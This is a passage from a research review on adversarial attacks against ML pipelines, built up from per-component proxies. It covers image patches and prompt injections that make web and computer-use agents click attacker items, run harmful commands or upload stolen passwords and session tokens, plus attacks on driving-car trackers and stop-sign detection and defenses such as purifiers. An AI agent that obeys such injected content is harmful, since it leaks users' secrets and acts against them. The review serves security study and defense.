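3. Compute gradients through these versions, so that a single alteration makes the model choose the item wherever it appears.
4. Count only the few tokens of the model's answer that the agent's code turns into a click, and ignore the explanation around them.

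The attack averages over page layouts, just as the method that produced the 3D-printed turtle averaged over transformations. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 on one picture, it succeeded 91.9% of the time on average across four agent configurations. Step 4 accounts for much of that success. The attack succeeded 70.4% of the time when it tried to control the model's whole answer, an average of 88 tokens instead of about 10.

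The agent's later steps rarely reversed the effect of the attack. With WebMirage, an agent called SeeAct clicked the attacker's chosen item in 90.0% of tasks, and in 86.9% it went on to complete the purchase or booking. Most of the runs that stopped in between hit page-loading errors, pop-ups or login requirements. The attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time against a consistency check based on Wu and colleagues' idea, because WebMirage changes which item the model selects and doesn't need to change how the model would describe the picture.

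An attack is much less effective when the attacker copies the model without accounting for the code around it. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained image patches directly on five open models that operate a computer, to make the agent run a harmful terminal command, such as copying the user's private key or stopping a VPN service. Over 600 runs, the model produced the command 84.5% of the time, and the agent's code accepted it as an action 47.0% of the time. The command had its intended effect in 20.3% of runs, about a quarter as often as the model produced it. In some of these successful runs, the agent then carried on with the user's task, which would make the attack hard to notice.

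The strong reading nearly held where the attacker optimised through the complete pipeline, and failed badly where they optimised for the model alone. However, the tasks in the two studies are too different to compare directly, since a click is easier to cause than a working terminal command.

### How good are proxies for current agents?

WebMirage needs the model's weights, so its 91.9% success rate is little evidence about agents built on closed models. Han and colleagues also tested finished pictures on models other than the ones they were made for. Between closely related models, such as Phi-3 Vision and its successor Phi-3.5 Vision, the success rate was 81.2% to 93.5%. Between different model families, it was 4.5% to 23.8%. Even across families, the picture made the attacker's command more probable on every model tested, but usually not by enough to change the agent's click. The models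 were small and mostly from 2023 and 2024.

For closed systems, most of the evidence comes from chatbots that describe pictures. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), for example, reports targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. They used public CLIP encoders to alter a photo of a candy watch so that its features resembled those of an Apple Watch, then put it into a page of Amazon search results. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than the others. This was a single demonstration, and the agent did not go on to buy the watch.

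Tests by Zhang and colleagues also show that the same picture can affect a system's components differently. An image generator from Google refused every request to draw a public figure smoking a cigar by a pool. After they altered the photos supplied with the requests to resemble computer-generated faces, it accepted 86% of the requests, and most of the drawings they inspected still showed the real person. They suggest that the part that decides whether to allow a request relies on the distorted features, while the part that draws follows what is visible. If so, the attack works because it fools only the first part, since an alteration that also fooled the second would have produced a drawing of a stranger.

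Giving an agent a search tool may not help it notice the error, because the tool can have the same weakness as the model. When Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of Donald Trump to resemble Elon Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk.

Text on the page protects agents more. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed against every model they tested, probably because the models could read the words around the photograph. To succeed, they had to alter the whole screenshot, which a seller on a shopping site can't do. For pictures of medicine boxes, where the text is part of the picture, they raised the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 32/255. These results fit Wu and colleagues' simulation, in which truthful text nearby roughly halved the success rate of attacks on small pictures.

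### Attacks that need no proxy

The most successful attack on GPT-4o in Wu and colleagues' tests was prompt injection, which worked 40% of the time. The attacker wrote instructions into the product description, and the attack worked when the language model treated them as a request from its user. Prompt injection requires no gradients and no copy of any component, so its success rate doesn't measure how vulnerable an agent is to attacks developed on a copy of one of its components.

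Newer models resist simple injection attacks much better. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that standard injection templates succeeded at most 5% of the time against GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that attacks written for the particular scenario succeeded 2.1% to 5.6% of the time. The captioner attack often ends up as injected text, so it would probably be much weaker against these models too. But a picture that merely looks like a different product contains no instruction for the model to refuse, so Zhang and colleagues argue that training a model to reject harmful or unauthorised requests is irrelevant to their attack, because the model answers truthfully about what it perceives.

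An attacker can also use a proxy to find injections that work, but their success depends on which proxy they choose. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition. None of the injections that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. Injections that had beaten robust models transferred widely. The models that are easiest to obtain may therefore be the least useful for attacking the best-defended agents.

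*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found much better transfer between models of modest size. Its attack pages, optimised on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compromised agents built on Gemma and Muse models more than 80% of the time under every defence tested. These rates include only pages that had already worked on Qwen in at least two of three runs, but they are still far above the 4.5% to 23.8% that Han and colleagues measured for altered pictures transferred between model families. Separately trained models apparently interpret instructions more similarly than they interpret faint visual patterns.

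### When agents pass work to one another

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own role and tools. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, gave the same web tasks, tools and models to a single agent and to a team. The attacker controlled only web pages and used plain text. In one attack, the attacker used a fake Amazon login page to try to collect the user's saved password. In another, the shop's checkout failed, and the attacker planted a forum post with advice to save the session's secret tokens to a file and upload it to a "validation" site. The table gives the share of 36 runs in which the attacker got everything.

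| Model | Password, one agent | Password, team | Tokens, one agent | Tokens, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Splitting the work among several agents often made attacks succeed that a single agent could resist. In the token attack, one agent reads the forum post and asks another to save the file, then asks it to upload the file. By the second request, the file-handling agent no longer has the context that the file contains secrets, and the request comes from another agent on its team instead of from a stranger's post. With GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded less often against teams than against a single agent. Most of the failed attacks on the GPT teams failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, not because the team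 was more careful.

Using several agents together also makes new attacks possible. In an attack built by Malla and Siby, a website prompts one agent for its role, then prompts a second agent to hand a task back to the first. The two agents wait for each other and the run crashes. This happened in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2 and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually detected the attack.

The effects of an altered picture can also spread through a team of agents. *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that edited both the picture and the question given to a coordinating agent and six specialists. Another AI model made the edits, so the attack needed no gradients. With GPT-4o, the attack spoiled between 34.5% and 43.2% of the team's otherwise correct answers, depending on how the agents reasoned. In 58.8% of failures from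 attacks on the team's inputs, several agents gave the same or compatible wrong answers. This agreement may have arisen partly because errors spread from one agent to another and partly because several agents looked at the same altered picture.

Gradient-based attacks are most threatening when all the agents run the same model. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) simulates 128 agents that exchange pictures, all using the open model LLaVA-1.5 and a CLIP-based system for retrieving pictures from their albums. An attacker with a copy of LLaVA and a copy of CLIP therefore has exact proxies for every agent. The simulation starts with four infected agents, and if each infected agent passed the altered picture to one new agent per round, all 128 would have it after five rounds. A mixture of models should slow the spread, because altered pictures transfer poorly between model families.

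How far an attack spreads depends on the agents' roles as well as on how they are connected. In *ACIArena* (2026), an attack that almost always succeeded with one set of roles was largely ineffective with another, even though the agents were connected in the same way. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that compromised planners and coordinators influenced other agents the most, and specialists such as browsing agents the least, perhaps because agents normally take orders from a planner. This is mildly reassuring, since browsing agents are the ones that read untrusted pages. But in Malla and Siby's token attack, one specialist got another to comply with a request without a planner passing it on.

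## When do the remaining components stop the attack?

Errors often spread through a team of agents because each one acts on what the others pass on, but in a self-driving car the later components often stop them. A detector finds objects in each camera frame, a tracker links the detections into moving objects, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Researchers have fooled the detector many times without changing how the car drives. In several driving tests, no attack succeeded end to end, which is stronger evidence against the weakest-component view than the agent evaluator or the later malware levels, which stopped only some attacks.

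### Hiding an object for too few frames

Even a good detector sometimes misses an object for a frame or two, so trackers are built to tolerate gaps. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied a common design that processes 30 frames per second. It starts tracking an object after the detector finds it in 6 frames and stops after 60 frames without a match. A patch therefore has to hide a car from the detector for two seconds without a break before the tracker drops it.

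Jia and colleagues say the attack must succeed in over 98% of frames, because 59 out of 60 isn't enough. That figure may be too low. If frames were independent, a patch that worked in 98.3% of them would get through 60 in a row only about 36% of the time, and one that worked in 90% would almost never get through. In practice, a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so long runs are more common than they would be if frames were independent.

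The tracker's method of smoothing over errors also gives the attacker another option. It uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position from its estimated position and velocity, then corrects the prediction using the new detection. Jia and colleagues' attack, tracker hijacking, works as follows:

1. Make the detector miss the real car and report a box of similar shape, shifted slightly to one side.
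2. Keep the shift small enough that the tracker still matches the box to the same car. The correction then gives the track a false sideways velocity.
3. Stop once the track has drifted so far that the tracker no longer matches it to the real car.

The real car then has no track for 6 frames, and the false one can last for 60.

On 20 video clips, this took two to three frames on average. With three frames, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the car. An attack counted as successful if the tracker had lost the real car when the attack stopped, but losing the car doesn't always lead to a crash. A car ahead would be missing for only a fifth of a second, although a parked car that seemed to pull out for two seconds could cause an emergency stop. The researchers chose the clips by hand and altered them digitally.

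To choose the shift, the attacker has to know how the tracker matches boxes and how strongly a new detection changes its estimate. The attack took a similar number of frames on average for different start and stop thresholds, so the attacker may not need to know those exactly. But Jia and colleagues always planned the attack on the tracker they tested, so they did not measure how well it would work if planned on a poor copy.

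### Hiding a stop sign at the wrong distance

A car has to detect a stop sign early enough to brake. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published stop-sign attacks make a car run the sign. They printed the altered signs, filmed them outdoors at distances from 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them. They then simulated a car with a tracker, planner and controller, in which the sign was detected at the measured rates.

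The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector. None of the attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph in settings where the car stopped for an unaltered sign.

The 71.2% is itself misleading because it counts every missed detection as a successful attack. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five beyond 20 metres this detector never found even the unaltered sign. A sign with no patch would score about 66% by the same measure.

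The attacks also hid the sign at the wrong distances. At 30 mph, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 15 metres to stop. To cause a violation, the attacker has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is that close. Under one attack, the detector YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was already tracking the sign when it had to brake.

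Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacker computes the patch. They optimised it only for distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector finds an unaltered sign. They also weighted each apparent size by how often it occurs in the camera's frames as the car approaches at constant speed. A sign of width L at distance D is s = Lf/D wide in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. The car spends equal time on every metre, so the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². A width of 40 pixels is therefore four times as common as a width of 80 pixels. Earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally likely.

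The table shows the share of ten simulated runs in which the car broke the rule.

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

For YOLOv2, component success rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%, while the violation rate rose from 0% to 100%. The attacker had the detector's weights but needed no copy of the tracker, planner or controller, only a rough idea of the braking distance and the detector's range. Slower cars were harder to fool because they can brake later. The patch therefore has to keep working at close range, where the sign appears large and the attacks were weaker. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph required an extra smoothing term in the optimisation.

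Even the original attacks sometimes succeeded. At 35 mph, the attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in half the runs when the tracker dropped a sign after five missed frames and the car braked gently. An earlier attack that hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of runs before the redesign and 82% after it. The simulation dropped detections at random within each distance band, so long gaps between detections may be rarer than on a real road.

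### Cars that remember signs

Commercial cars are a harder target because the attacker has no copy of any component. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They used three published methods for hiding signs and computed each attack on two public detectors. With stop signs and speed limit signs, this gave 30 combinations, and they tried each one three times.

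Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked, and the other two hid the stop sign from one of the cars every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported consistent success against one commercial car in real driving. The two results are compatible, since an attack that reliably fools one car may still fail on others.

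The attacks may have failed partly because three of the four cars stored the locations of signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. These three still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

Suppose the approach to a sign gives the car m separate chances to store it, and an attack works at each one with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack must work every time. To create a fake sign, it only has to work once. If the chances are independent, the success rates are

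hiding: x^m, faking: 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking succeeds 97% of the time. The car's memory therefore protects it from hiding but makes it much more vulnerable to faking.

The researchers let x vary with distance in these formulas and recalculated the success of the three hiding methods against detectors whose weights the attacker had. The methods' average success rates were 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% per frame, but 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2% over the car's whole approach to the sign. When one method's attacks were transferred to other detectors, the formulas predicted 12.4% success for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one. The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the prediction about fake signs is still untested on the road.

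Memory can't explain all of the failures. The car without it resisted every attack, and the only car the researchers fooled had it. The tests may also have been unusually hard for the attacker because the cars drove at only 5 mph. At that speed, a 50-metre approach takes about 22 seconds, compared with less than 4 at 30 mph. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each second, it would keep the sign hidden for all 22 seconds about 10% of the time, and for 4 seconds about 66% of the time.

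An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car benefits from knowing how quickly and from how far away the car stores signs, but the attack still has to work throughout that range. Creating a fake sign requires much less knowledge.

### When other evidence can overrule the model

Wong, Fung and colleagues (2025) studied partial proxy access directly in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. Their attacker has the weights of the model that processes camera images but no access to the rest of the driving system. The researchers attacked three public driving agents by putting visible patches on roads in the CARLA simulator.

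Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane failed on TCP and NEAT, the only two agents with reported steering results, even though the patches changed the direction the model chose. Both agents compare the model's planned path with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, a rule replaces the model's direction with the one from GPS.

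The researchers then replaced the model's direction with a constant left turn, as an attacker with complete control of that output could. The car still stayed in its lane. When they switched off TCP's rules, the steering patches worked. On NEAT, the patches failed even without the rules, probably because the controller that converts the path into steering damped their effect. A constant left turn, however, took the car out of its lane.

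We can therefore infer almost nothing about steering in these agents from component success. We can infer much more about stopping, because the GPS rules correct the car's direction but do not make it drive on. To steer the car despite these rules, an attacker would have to know the rules and the route, and choose a place where the rules allow a dangerous turn. For TCP, Wong and colleagues found that the GPS rules alone make the steering attack impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

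A second sensor does not always protect the system in this way. Many cars combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances using laser pulses. A patch has little effect on the laser measurements, so they should still show the object. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six models that combine the two sensors by altering only the camera images. With a patch on the target object, the average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156. For a model that used only cameras, the score fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so adding lidar helped only a little.

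These models mix information from the two sensors before deciding whether an object is there. The distorted camera features can then outweigh correct lidar features, and no later step checks whether lidar alone would have found the object. Another design runs a separate detector for each sensor and combines the results, but Cheng and colleagues focused on models that mix the data earlier. A separate lidar detector would protect a pedestrian only if the system acted on the lidar detection even when the camera detector found nothing.

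How a model does the mixing also matters. A patch on the road lowered the average detection accuracy of two of the six models, in one case from 0.824 to 0.353, but had almost no effect on the other four. An attacker who wants to hide everything near a patch therefore has to know which model the car uses. Cheng and colleagues computed their attacks with full access to each model, so their results don't show what an attacker with a copy of only the camera branch could achieve. They also measured detection, not driving, and a tracker might have compensated for some of the missed objects.

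### Detail lost along the way

A printed pattern also has to work after a camera has captured it. Wong and colleagues' stopping patch worked on TCP only after they accounted for changes in colour, brightness and sharpness between the patch and the camera image. They also disabled the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, which made the task easier. On a real road, the attacker would have to know the camera's resolution and the likely light and viewing angles.

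Distance can also stop an attack by removing its detail. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign attack in a picture of a red camellia and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts in the driving simulator CARLA. They computed the patch on the public detector YOLOv5 and tested it on SimLingo, a driving agent that uses a language model. The patch stopped the car when it covered a real stop sign, and also when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian until the patch was as big as a sign. On a pedestrian of normal size, it never stopped the car in ten runs, even though SimLingo reported many more stop signs than pedestrians.

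Two pedestrians who each wore half the pattern stopped the car in 5 of 10 runs when they walked alongside it, and in none when they stood still. Walking kept the pattern in view for longer, so the car had already slowed by the time it reached the junction. The attacker had to know the camera's position to line up the two halves, and the car's speed to keep pace with it.

The adversarial pattern itself may have contributed little. The plain camellia, which resembles a stop sign, stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and two walking pedestrians in ordinary clothes did so once. With so few runs, the difference between 5 and 3 could easily be chance. The difference between walking and standing still is harder to attribute to chance.

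Components also discard detail before passing on their results. A typical detector reduces a picture to a list of boxes, each with a position, size, label and confidence score. The pattern that fooled the detector never reaches the tracker, so an attacker can influence the tracker only through false boxes, as in tracker hijacking. Models that combine camera and lidar features pass far more numbers between stages, which probably makes it easier for an attack to get through.

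Most of these results come from simulators. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) says a central reason for testing on real hardware is that fooling a component does not necessarily change how the car drives. *AD²* (2026) still runs complete driving agents in software, but measures the effect of attacks by traffic violations and how much of the route the car completes.

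### Finding the component at fault

When a system gives a wrong answer, its developer has to find out which component made the error and which ones only received bad input. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, propose a method that does not require knowing the correct outputs:

1. Run the system on an ordinary input and record what each component receives, what it outputs and which components run next.
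2. Alter the input, for example by adding fog to a picture, and record everything again.
3. Compare each component's two outputs using a rule for its task. A classifier's label must stay the same, for instance, and a detector's boxes must overlap the original ones by more than 90%.
4. Over many inputs, take the runs in which any component broke its rule, and calculate the share in which each component did so. Divide each share by the sum of all the shares to get that component's portion of the blame.

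Suppose a detector passes crops to a classifier, and in 100 runs at least one of them breaks its rule. The detector breaks its rule in 60 of these runs and the classifier in 80, so both do in 40. Dividing each share, 0.6 and 0.8, by their sum assigns 43% of the blame to the detector and 57% to the classifier. But if the detector caused all 40 shared errors, the problem started in the detector in 60 runs and in the classifier in only 40.

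The recorded order helps, because a classifier that fails after the detector has passed its check probably made its own error. However, the detector can pass the check and still cause the error. Widening the cheque reader's 200-pixel crop by 4 pixels can change the reading, yet it leaves an overlap of 98% and passes the check. For the shared errors, the developer could run the classifier again on the original crop. If the label returns to normal, the classifier inherited the error. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not cause, and leave interventions to future work.

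SETA also counts a run as a system failure if any component breaks its rule, even if a later one corrects the error. A tester would have to record the final output separately to measure how many errors the later components correct. The published scores for a railway inspection system are hard to interpret as shares of blame, because the formula requires them to add up to 1 and they do not. The tests used weather effects and noise, but an attacker's alterations could produce a different pattern of errors.

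Attribution is even harder in teams of language models. *POIROT* (2026), which has the agents audit their own work, introduced faults into a simulated clinical team. For each of three models, 60 trials had a fault involving the agent that makes the initial diagnosis. A single evaluator identified the exact fault in 2, 0 and 1 of those trials, and typically blamed a later agent or found no fault. The agents' own audit identified it in 15 trials for each model. When several faults occurred at once, even the best combination of model and method was right only 29% of the time.

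## Does hiding, varying or hardening components protect the system?

A developer who finds a weak component can hide it, vary it so that public copies make poor proxies, or harden it so that attacks on it fail. Any of these can work against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense, but an attacker who does know is harder to stop.

### Secrecy as a cost to the attacker

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the whole system. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, has to stay hidden. Cryptographers still follow this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

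Collado and Stangl note that their attack could be read to mean that security requires "locking down model weights" if attackers can break a pipeline by copying one public component. They call this an inversion of Kerckhoffs's principle and say they do not advocate it. They also defend publishing the attack, arguing that it is natural enough that criminals may already use something similar, and that defenders need to study it.

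Secret weights give weaker protection than a secret cipher key. A cipher key is random, and a guess that is 99% right is useless. Weights come from training, often on data that other people also have, and attacks built on a proxy that only roughly resembles the deployed model can still transfer to it. A key is also easy to replace, whereas a vendor whose private encoder leaks may have to retrain everything that depends on it. Gmail's secret scrambling key is closer to what Kerckhoffs had in mind, although changing it would mean retraining the file-type model.

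Secrecy can still be useful if it makes attacks more difficult. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) gives the example of copy protection, which an attacker can defeat just by learning where the software hides its key. An expert can do this easily, but most attackers are not experts.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, measured how much protection secrecy can give a model when the defender takes that secrecy into account in training. Their attacker can download any public model for the task but can't train a new one, see the private model's weights or send it many queries. The defender computes attacks on three or four public models, chosen to cover different kinds of training, and trains the private model to resist them. They then tested 264 combinations of public model and attack method. Under the most damaging combination, their ImageNet classifier was right on 63.0%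 of pictures, compared with 36.2% for the best conventional adversarially trained model of the same design. On unaltered pictures it scored 78.6%, close to the 80.4% of an undefended model, while the conventional robust model scored 63.0%.

All of PubDef's protection depends on keeping its weights secret. An attacker who has them can reduce its accuracy to 0%. The researchers also warn that a well-funded attacker could train a private proxy, perhaps by using the target model to label the training data.

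### Identifying a hidden encoder

Hiding which public component a system uses gives much less protection than hiding private weights. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows how an outsider can identify the encoder behind an image classification service. For each candidate encoder, the attacker creates noise images by adjusting random noise until the candidate gives it nearly the same features as an ordinary photograph. Other encoders will usually give these images different features. The attacker then sends the photographs and the noise images to the service. If one candidate's noise images get the same labels as the matching photographs much more often than the other candidates' noise images do, the service probably uses that candidate.

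In tests with six candidates and 18 services, the method identified the right encoder for 16 services and none for the other two. Testing a service for all six candidates takes about 310 queries. Preparing the noise images cost about $100 per candidate, because Fu and colleagues assumed the attacker could only query the candidates. An attacker who can download the candidates' weights can use gradients instead.

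Some of the 16 identifications rest on little evidence. In one, only one of 50 noise images matched. In six tests where the researchers left the right encoder off the list, the method once chose a wrong encoder, also from a single match. An attacker could reduce such errors by using more images. The method also identified the encoder of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-13B from seven similar candidates. The researchers then used that encoder to make pictures that looked like harmless mosaics but LLaVA read as false medical information.

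An attacker has to identify a hidden component only once. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the queries used to identify hidden crops and resizes don't have to be repeated for each picture the attacker alters afterwards.

### What defenders gain from openness

Secrecy also keeps out people who would report flaws. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) model hackers who choose which system to examine. Some report the flaws they find and others exploit them. Suppose examining a closed system takes $1,000 of effort and examining an open one costs nothing. If someone who would report flaws expects a $500 reward and a criminal expects $50,000, only the criminal will examine the closed system. In the full model, where skills and rewards vary from person to person, Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one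 to have its flaws found first by someone who exploits them. The proof requires that at least some of the hackers who report flaws can examine open systems at no cost.

The argument applies better to ordinary software flaws than to adversarial examples. In the argument's model, the first person to find a flaw decides the outcome, because a reported flaw gets fixed. No one knows how to patch a classifier's adversarial weaknesses in this way, and anyone who downloads published weights can go on computing exact gradients from them.

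Public weights also help defenders. PubDef's developers trained it against attacks computed on public models, and couldn't have built it without those models. A vendor can keep much of this benefit by publishing one set of weights and deploying another, as Gmail now does with its router. Withholding weights also can't recall the published encoders that many systems already use.

### Eight purifiers and one attack

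Varying a component helps only if the new version has different weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether defences that work differently also fail differently. Its main experiment used purifiers, which clean a picture before a classifier labels it. Each system is f(g(x)), where g is the purifier and f is an ordinary ResNet-50.

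They attacked eight purifiers. One averages neighbouring pixels, one adds noise and then blurs the image, and one applies heavy JPEG compression. The other five use diffusion models, which are image generators that have learned to remove noise. These five typically add noise to drown out the attacker's pattern, then reconstruct a clean picture.

The rules allow the attacker only to transfer attacks from one system of their own, to which they have full access. They can't query the target, see its gradients or combine several proxies. Here the attacker's purifier was DDIM, a light diffusion purifier that removes the noise in three steps. The attack, PGDTransfer, uses 40 steps of projected gradient descent and averages each gradient over five runs because the purifier behaves randomly. Attacking one picture took 2.3 minutes.

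The table shows how often each system gave a wrong answer at a budget of 4/255.

| Purifier in the target | No attack | Attack ignores purifiers | Attack made through DDIM | Attack made through averaging filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Noise and blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
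| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% | 9.8% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 80.4% for the DDIM attack, which includes the classifier with no purifier, fooled 87.6% of the time. The average for the eight systems with purifiers is 79.5%. Those systems misread about 7% of the pictures without any attack, so the attack added roughly 72 percentage points.

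The purifiers did protect the classifier from an attacker who ignored them. Against DiffPure, that attack caused hardly more errors than no attack. The choice of proxy also mattered a great deal. Attacks made through the averaging filter mostly failed against diffusion purifiers, while attacks made through DDIM worked against every type. Wang and colleagues attribute this to strong purifiers leaving few places where an alteration can survive. An attack confined to those places will probably survive weaker purifiers too, but an attack made through a weak one relies on places that a stronger one cleans.

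Some defences choose a purifier at random for each picture so that the attacker can't predict which one will be used. The attack's expected success rate is then its average over the pool. For the DDIM attack on the five diffusion purifiers, that average is 72.6%, so the random choice would add little protection.

### Why the budget was 4/255

Many transfer studies let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16/255. Wang and colleagues argue that a change of that size can spoil a picture for almost any model, whether or not the models share a weakness. They attacked a ResNet-50 with OPS, the most transferable attack they tried on ordinary classifiers, and tested the altered pictures on three other undefended networks. The attack succeeded on average 71.9% of the time at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. At 16/255, PGDTransfer succeeded against every purifier on every picture, so using that limit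 would have hidden all the differences in the table.

They also used three other checks:

- The attack must produce a chosen wrong label, which general damage rarely does. At 16/255, the DDIM attack did this for 80.9% of pictures on average across the eight purifiers. No attack made on the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged more than 11.7% on the other classifiers.
- The attacker's model and the target have the same architecture, but only one has had adversarial training. Plain attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to a robust one 0.4% of the time, and 5.6% of the time in the other direction, so a shared architecture is not enough.
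- The test uses only pictures that every system gets right before the attack. The errors in the table's "No attack" column suggest that the researchers did not apply this check fully to the purifiers.

### Mapping where models are sensitive

Wang and colleagues also drew "adversarial sensitivity maps", which mark each colour value of each pixel as +1 if raising it would noticeably raise the classifier's loss, −1 if raising it would noticeably lower the loss, and 0 if it has little effect. The cosine similarity of two maps was close to zero for pairs of ordinary classifiers and positive for pairs of adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed.

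Some purifiers have no usable gradient, so the researchers map them by experiment. They add five random noise patterns to a picture and observe how each value in the purified output changes. They mark a value 0 if it barely changes, −1 if it changes in the same direction whatever the noise, and +1 otherwise. An attacker can use only the places marked +1.

All pairs of purifiers had similar maps, but this is weaker evidence than the result for classifiers. If two purifiers each marked a random 80% of places +1 and the rest 0, their maps would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 by chance. Part of the similarity may therefore only reflect how many places each purifier leaves sensitive. Comparing the maps with randomly shuffled ones would show how much of the similarity exceeds chance.

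### Robust classifiers and encoders

Attacks transferred much less between adversarially trained classifiers. Across four architectures, attacks made on one robust classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. Even with full access to the target, the same attack succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time, so Wang and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the full-access rate. For example, attacks made on Swin-B fooled ViT-B on 13.6% of pictures, about a third of the 42.0% achieved with full access. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", describes the purifier results well, but for robust classifiers it is so far only a prediction about what stronger attacks would do.

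Robust image encoders gave a similar result when LLaVA used them to answer questions about pictures. Attacks made on ordinary CLIP succeeded 35.0% of the time against the system with ordinary CLIP, but at most 0.6% of the time against systems with robust encoders. Attacks made on the robust encoder FARE succeeded 11.6% of the time against the system with SimCLIP, another robust encoder, nearly as often as attacks made on SimCLIP itself (12.8%). Against the system with ordinary CLIP, attacks made on FARE succeeded only 2.2% of the time with a perturbation budget of 4/255, but 31.0% of the time with 16/255. The strong transfer from FARE in VEAttack's tests may therefore have depended on the larger budgets used there.

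### The classifier that stayed the same

In every purifier experiment, the attacker's system and the target contained the same ResNet-50. In the encoder experiments, they shared the connecting layer and the language model. The attacker therefore had an exact copy of everything except the component under study.

Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the downstream model the same to isolate the effect of the purifier or encoder. They argue that the shared model can't cause transfer alone, because transfer would then be high with any purifier or encoder. They point out that attacks failed to transfer from CLIP to robust encoders and from the averaging filter to most diffusion purifiers.

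This shows that sharing a downstream model is not enough for an attack to transfer, but the attack may still need a shared one. At the same budget, plain attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time. An attack made through DDIM and a ResNet-50 might therefore do poorly against DiffPure followed by a different private classifier, but the study did not test this.

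The 80.4% figure therefore applies best to a company that puts a private purifier in front of a public classifier. The attacker has the classifier and a rough substitute for the purifier, which is a form of partial proxy access. Changing only the purifier would help this company little, but changing the classifier as well might help a lot.

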